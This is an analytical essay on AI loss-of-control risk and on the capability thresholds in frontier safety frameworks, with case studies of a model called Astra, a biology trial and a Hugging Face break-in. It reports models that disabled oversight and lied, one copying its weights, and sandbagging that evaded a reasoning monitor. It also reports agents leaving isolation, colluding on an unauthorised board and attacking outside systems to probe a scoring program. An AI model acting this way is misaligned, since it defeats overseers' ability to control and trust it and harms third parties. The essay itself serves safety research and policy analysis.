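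Capabilities are only one of three conditions in the 2026 report. The system must also have a propensity to use them in ways that undermine control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it is allowed to do. A customer service chatbot, for example, has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than a system with access to cloud computing.

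The report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems had shown rudimentary forms of these capabilities in laboratories but could not combine them reliably in the real world. In one study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights to new servers.

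Part of that verdict is out of date, because it relied on AI agents failing at longer tasks, and the time horizons METR measures have lengthened since. Those measurements are still weak evidence about whether a system could keep operating while people tried to shut it down.

In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this claim, and the same sentence appears in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), so the claim is not an independent judgement of the newest models.

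### How good the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control. Three researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and had findings that would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

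The eight properties include some that are not usually treated as markers of intelligence. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training. In one example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead.

Uuk and colleagues judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, persuasion and self-preservation. The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean the property is unlikely. The two available studies on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against the property.

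The last result seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which states that leading models are starting to reliably show instances of situational awareness in tests. This may be because the two sources use different evidence. The report's examples come from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which included remarks that its task might be a test. Uuk and colleagues were concerned that a model may answer questions about itself correctly from memorised facts about AI models rather than from self-knowledge. They add that more generous scoring could shift their result to "weakly plausible".

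The ability to recognise a test probably matters more for safety than any deeper self-knowledge. A model that detects that a task is artificial can behave differently in it, even if it has little other information about itself.

The studies cover models available up to mid-2025, and none of them did well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. New studies can test newer models, but making their tests realistic is harder. A fully realistic test of escape would give a dangerous system a real chance to escape, which responsible researchers won't do. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn that weak evidence about the most dangerous properties may reflect limits on what researchers can test rather than the absence of the capability.

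### Whether greater intelligence means greater danger

There are good reasons to expect more intelligent systems to be more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm. A more capable model could help with more of the steps needed to cause it. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of research on what models know about themselves and their situation, reports that deception, situational awareness and long-horizon planning seem to improve together in advanced models. The strong general factor in language models' test scores also suggests that abilities tend to rise together.

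A general score is still a poor measure of danger. A system could gain points on Hendrycks and colleagues' list for keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly and be hardly any more dangerous. Intensive training in finding software flaws could make the same system much more dangerous without raising its score.

A system's propensities can matter more than its abilities. Suppose system A succeeds in 90% of the cyberattacks it attempts but attempts only one per million sessions, while system B succeeds in 10% but attempts one per thousand sessions. Over ten million sessions, A would carry out about nine successful attacks and B about a thousand.

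This comparison assumes that propensities stay the same. If a criminal got hold of both systems and could make them attack on command, A would be nine times as effective. This is a good reason to follow Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb and assume, when judging a model's danger, that someone will misuse it or that its goals will go wrong. Under that assumption, a more capable system is usually more dangerous, as long as the added capability helps to cause harm.

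### Whether danger requires generality

A system that falls short of AGI can still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of dangerous AI separately from AGI. A "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A "Cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. A "Recursive AI" could do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI systems without human help.

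A system could meet some of these definitions without being an AGI, and an AGI could fail to meet some of them. Very few well-educated adults could engineer a pathogen, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in every domain would not necessarily be a Pandemic AI. A Pandemic AI might be unable to recognise speech or remember last week's conversation.

The three kinds of AI differ in how broad a range of abilities they need. A Cyberwarfare AI has to plan, and to adapt when defenders respond. A Pandemic AI has to design a pathogen and also produce it in a laboratory. A model that could only design pathogens would not meet the definition, but it could still be very dangerous if used by someone with a laboratory.

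A Recursive AI might start out narrow and then broaden. *Superintelligence 8* describes a system that uses its skill in AI research to give itself social skills. Bostrom thought it unclear whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without acquiring the rest.

One member of the reading group worried about even narrower systems, such as one that plans wars or trades shares. An army or a hedge fund might use such a system for its ordinary purpose, and others might be unable to stop it before it did great damage.

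Loss of control probably requires a wider range of capabilities than misuse does, because no human accomplice supplies the ones the system lacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would have to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Carlsmith still doesn't think that loss of control requires AGI. His three properties are a deliberately low standard, so some systems that have them might not be very threatening. He doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

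### Power and control instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence gets too much attention in arguments about AI risk, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but are far more powerful because they have better technology. If people stay in control of AI, it will add to human power as earlier technologies did.

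Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to focus on keeping AI systems from gaining power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs. They also expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

They doubt that greater intelligence would help much with some tasks that matter for power, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is more persuasive than elite debaters, but this isn't a direct test of the prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly a serious sacrifice.

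Bostrom argues that people dominate other species because of slightly better mental faculties, and that much greater intelligence would therefore bring extreme power. Some objections cast doubt on whether general intelligence explains this dominance. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asks why the key change should have been general intelligence instead of a better ability to store and communicate information. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that an uneducated person with no help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

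Carlsmith still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than people calls for extreme caution. If human power comes from groups and technology, AI systems could also form groups and invent technology, and they can share information with one another more easily than people can. His argument also partly avoids the objection because his first property covers only abilities that bring power in today's world.

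The main disagreement is about whether controls will work. Narrow permissions limit a system only as long as it can't hack around them, and an audit is of little use if the system can deceive the auditor. Many of the abilities on the risk lists could help a system evade controls in these ways. A system's power may therefore depend on its abilities as well as on what its owners allow.

People may also give AI systems power they could have withheld. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competition could push companies to give AI broader permissions or use it in more critical settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power, but they make it harder to be confident that companies will keep AI under control.

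## How safety frameworks and laws use capability lists

Many leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that name some dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and promise certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. These frameworks are based on the idea that a model able to attack a power grid needs stronger precautions than one that can't. People may agree on this even if they disagree about whether AI can be kept under control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks.

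Some laws now refer to thresholds too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and explain how they set and assess their thresholds. Companies that follow the EU's *Code of Practice* must also define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do.

### From a harm to a safeguard

A company using this method describes a harm, works out which capability the harm requires, sets a threshold for that capability, tests its models against the threshold, and adds safeguards to any model that crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Californian law also covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion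 in damage.

To cause a long power cut across a large region through software, for example, an attacker might have to find a flaw that the software's makers don't know about (a zero-day) and write a program that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Few people can do this to a well-protected system, so a model that could do it unaided would remove an obstacle. Explaining how power grids work would not remove one, since textbooks already do that.

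OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five conditions. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and tests must exist that show how close a model is to being able to cause it. The harm must be severe, and people must not have been able to cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021. It must also either take effect at once or be impossible to put right.

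OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

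OpenAI's staff then run automated tests with pass marks they chose in advance, and may ask experts to investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results and anything else it finds relevant, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders make the final decision.

### How Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the level as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

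One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. A model can earn up to 16 marks for partial progress on each flaw, and it gets full credit if any of its five attempts runs the attacker's own code. Astra scored 100%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the flaws were public and Astra's training data may have included information about them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

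OpenAI therefore made a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

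These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, since Astra can't have memorized flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI's main examples are a browser and an operating system, and someone still has to decide whether success against these counts as success against "many" important systems.

Most attacks involve more than finding a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges to test models on longer attacks. One range imitates a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

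The range resembles a real attack more closely than a set of separate flaws does, because a model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the next. But it has no defenders responding to the attack, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but weaker evidence of how it would do against the well-protected targets in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

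### Safeguards for Astra

OpenAI identified two ways a model with Astra's skills could cause severe harm. Someone might misuse it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added programs that check for them, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task.

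The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI was still working on them in August 2026. By then it had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a break-in by its own agents in July, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

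The threshold seems to have slowed OpenAI down, though the break-in makes it hard to say by how much. But OpenAI specified, tested and approved the safeguards within a few weeks, while it had a valuable product waiting. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

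### Four current lists

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, uses "critical capability levels", which play much the same role as OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, presents its thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. This table compares these levels and thresholds with OpenAI's April 2025 list, still its latest published version, and with the EU's *Code of Practice*.

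| Concern | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU *Code of Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Critical capability level | Listed capability |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Grouped with the above | Grouped with the above |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Critical capability level | Listed capability |
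| Automating AI research | Tracked | Threshold for automating research in key fields | In a joint domain with misalignment | Listed capability |
| Influencing people | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Critical capability level for harmful manipulation | Listed capability |
| Escaping or undermining control | Under research | Threshold for opportunities for serious sabotage | In a joint domain with AI research | Several capabilities and propensities |

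Many of these items were among the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. The companies' lists are shorter than the EU's because a company that sets a threshold has to test for it and decide what to do when a model crosses it, while the Code only requires companies to consider the capabilities it lists.

Companies can also set very different thresholds under the same heading. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if it is as useful as giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the higher Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached even the High level. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that could automate or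 greatly speed up the work of large, top-class research teams, so a model could plausibly cross one company's first threshold long before the other's.

The Code lists affordances separately from capabilities and propensities. Affordances are features of a model's situation that give it the chance to cause harm, such as its access to tools and sensitive data, how closely people supervise it, and how many people use it.

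A model skilled at breaking into networks has few affordances for an attack if it has no internet connection and a person approves each command. If a company connects it to the internet and lets it work overnight, its capabilities are the same but the risk is greater. Anthropic's sabotage threshold also partly accounts for this, since it depends in part on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access.

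### Why items come and go

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had four categories, including persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, explaining that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

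Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reports that the level covers models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations.

The two companies may have agreed about what models could do but judged it by different conditions. OpenAI's conditions are easier to meet for sudden disasters, such as an epidemic or a power cut, than for harm that builds up as many people gradually change their minds. It is also hard to show that AI caused a particular political outcome, or that people couldn't have achieved it with ordinary propaganda. A company that asks whether a model could severely damage a country's politics over several years may reach a different answer.

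Later evidence on this choice is mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI succeeded against elite debaters, which makes the capability look more important. But most of the effect faded within months, which makes it look less like the irreparable harm that OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI still can't ignore the subject in Europe, because it has signed the *Code of Practice*, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess.

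Other items have moved because of practical problems with testing. OpenAI now lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research subject, mainly because nobody can study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. It also split its old "model autonomy" category into three. It set thresholds for self-improvement but made the other two, working for long periods without direction and surviving as a self-copying program, research subjects because it did not yet understand those risks well enough.

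Companies also revise their thresholds when models approach them or when the companies think through new risks. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It also added a threshold for helping states with moderate resources to develop weapons. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework has a second kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the changes, describes this as an improvement but faults the company for still relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

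If a company leaves a capability off its list, that is weak evidence that the capability is harmless, because the company may have no good test for it or may deal with it elsewhere.

### High marks in biology and a trial with novices

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives real help to novices (people with only a basic technical background) in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in noticing what has gone wrong. It tests whether a model could help with this using four sets of questions, each with a pass mark. Three of the pass marks are based on the scores of strong human experts. The fourth, for the questions on tacit knowledge, is the score a person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

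Astra sometimes refuses to answer, which could make it look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting well-known laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
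| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions and a pass mark of 48. Astra got 38 right and refused 16. In the second score, refusals count as correct, which brings the total to 54. Whether Astra passed depends on how many of the 16 it could have answered. OpenAI assumes it could have answered them all, which is reasonable for a safety test.

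Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI considers this a precaution and says that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. OpenAI also ran four tests related to the Critical threshold, on predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Astra failed all four.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This decision required judgement because no test score determines how much help would cross the threshold.

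Having novices use AI is a better way to find out whether it helps them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks represented the main stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

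If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages mean about four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Together, they suggest that AI may have helped a little with individual steps without getting many more people through the whole process.

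The trial is good evidence against inferring danger directly from test scores. Models of the time already did well on written biology questions, yet novices who used them did not do much better in the laboratory. A person can get correct advice and still contaminate a sample. Novices may also not know which questions to ask, whereas a written test provides the questions.

The trial is much weaker evidence about present risks. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to exist. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, which is one of the dangers OpenAI's Critical threshold covers.

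### Models that recognise tests

In the biology tests, OpenAI can correct for refusals because a refusal is visible. A model could also do badly on purpose by giving plausible wrong answers. Researchers call this sandbagging. It matters most in safety testing, because a low score can exempt a model from restrictions.

A model has to recognise tests to sandbag selectively. It might recognise them from small signs, such as an unusually tidy problem or a company that doesn't seem to exist. The same ability weakens tests of propensity. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real, but never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rule in only 2% of them, and the testers will underestimate the problem tenfold.

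Some test results remain useful even when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can't pretend to find a zero-day, so Astra's successes in cybersecurity are sound evidence of ability whether or not it knew that OpenAI was testing it. Bad behaviour in a test is also still a warning. But reassuring results, such as low scores on dangerous capabilities and good behaviour under supervision, are weaker evidence, and a company needs these results to release a model with few restrictions.

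One defence is to read a model's written reasoning, where it may mention that a task looks like a test or that it intends to do badly. OpenAI tried this with Astra on questions about dangerous knowledge. When researchers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor flagged nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company probably could not reliably catch it.

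AISI's tests help to explain the change, because a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence when the model can work out more without it. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning, using a scale similar to METR's time horizon, which is based on how long problems take people. Astra solved problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have encountered some of the problems in training.

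The experiments show that Astra could hide its underperformance when OpenAI's researchers told it to, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, the finding limits how much anyone can conclude from Astra's low results elsewhere, including the four biology tests on which it fell short of the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Both are difficult when the sandbagging is secret, because the testers first have to suspect it.

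### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of cyber capabilities in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working exploits.

METR investigated and published a report on 26 August. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

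The agents needed considerable skill to do this, so capability was part of the cause. But OpenAI has said that Astra, the first model it designated as Critical, its highest level, wasn't involved. The agents therefore broke into a real company's systems without any model rated at that level. The incident shows that a model below the threshold can cause real trouble, but it doesn't prove that the threshold was too high, because the damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

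The Code's other two headings, propensities and affordances, cover much of the rest. The agents had a propensity to investigate the scoring program instead of keeping to their task. They also had affordances that OpenAI hadn't meant to give them, including a way to reach outside systems and a way to communicate. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the same capabilities were much less dangerous in ordinary use than in the laboratory.

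A model may be more dangerous during training and testing than after public release, because it may not yet have learned to respect limits and testers may have switched off its safeguards to find out what it can do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now believes frontier models should train without live internet access, and that it judges its protections against both a model's capabilities and the access the model has.

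OpenAI used the incident to design a test of propensity. The test gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests simulating the original conditions, while Astra never did.

Tests by AISI are less reassuring. In September TNW reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out unrequested simulated attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

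These findings can both be correct. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had studied closely, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of mistake without learning to avoid others. AISI's figures also combine propensity with capability, because they count only completed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted the attack more than 6.3% of the time but sometimes failed. Testers would need to report attempts as well as successes to separate propensity from capability.

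### Why companies might keep thresholds anyway

Harm depends on a model's tendencies and the tools and access it has, as well as on its capabilities, so it might seem better to drop capability thresholds and judge the overall risk of each use.

But capability is the hardest of the three to take away. A company can quickly change a model's permissions, and a thief who copies the model can ignore them. Users sometimes find ways around a model's training to refuse. But if a model can't find a zero-day, stealing or tricking it won't change that unless someone also improves the model. Measured capability is therefore a useful estimate of how much harm a model could do if the other protections failed.

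Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of acting. Developers have strong reasons to find the risks acceptable when a valuable model is ready for release. OpenAI defined Critical more than a year before Astra met the definition, and outsiders could compare the model against it. Without that definition, a claim that Astra was "very good at cybersecurity but safe enough" would have been much harder to dispute.

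Underestimating a model's danger can also do more harm than overestimating it. If OpenAI treats a model as High when it isn't, it will refuse or delay some legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. If it fails to treat a model as High when it should, the result could be an epidemic. This is a good reason to act on tests that overestimate danger, provided that companies keep checking whether the restrictions are necessary.

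These arguments assume that companies will keep their promises. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may lose business without making the world much safer, but a threshold gives much less protection if the company's response depends on how competitors behave.

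Outside checks could make the promises more reliable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run that uses trial and error. This documentation would have to cover the model's surroundings and behaviour as well as its test scores, so it could fill in some of what a threshold leaves out.

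OpenAI's leaders have also proposed thresholds that would apply to every company. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology news site InfoCom, companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a threshold. This would reduce the disadvantage that more cautious companies face. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests.

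Perplexity is a measure of general ability, so this proposal moves away from lists of dangerous capabilities. This has some appeal because a general measure might give warning of dangers that nobody has listed. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Like other general scores, perplexity could miss the effect of intensive training in one dangerous skill, which a separate test of that skill would be more likely to reveal.
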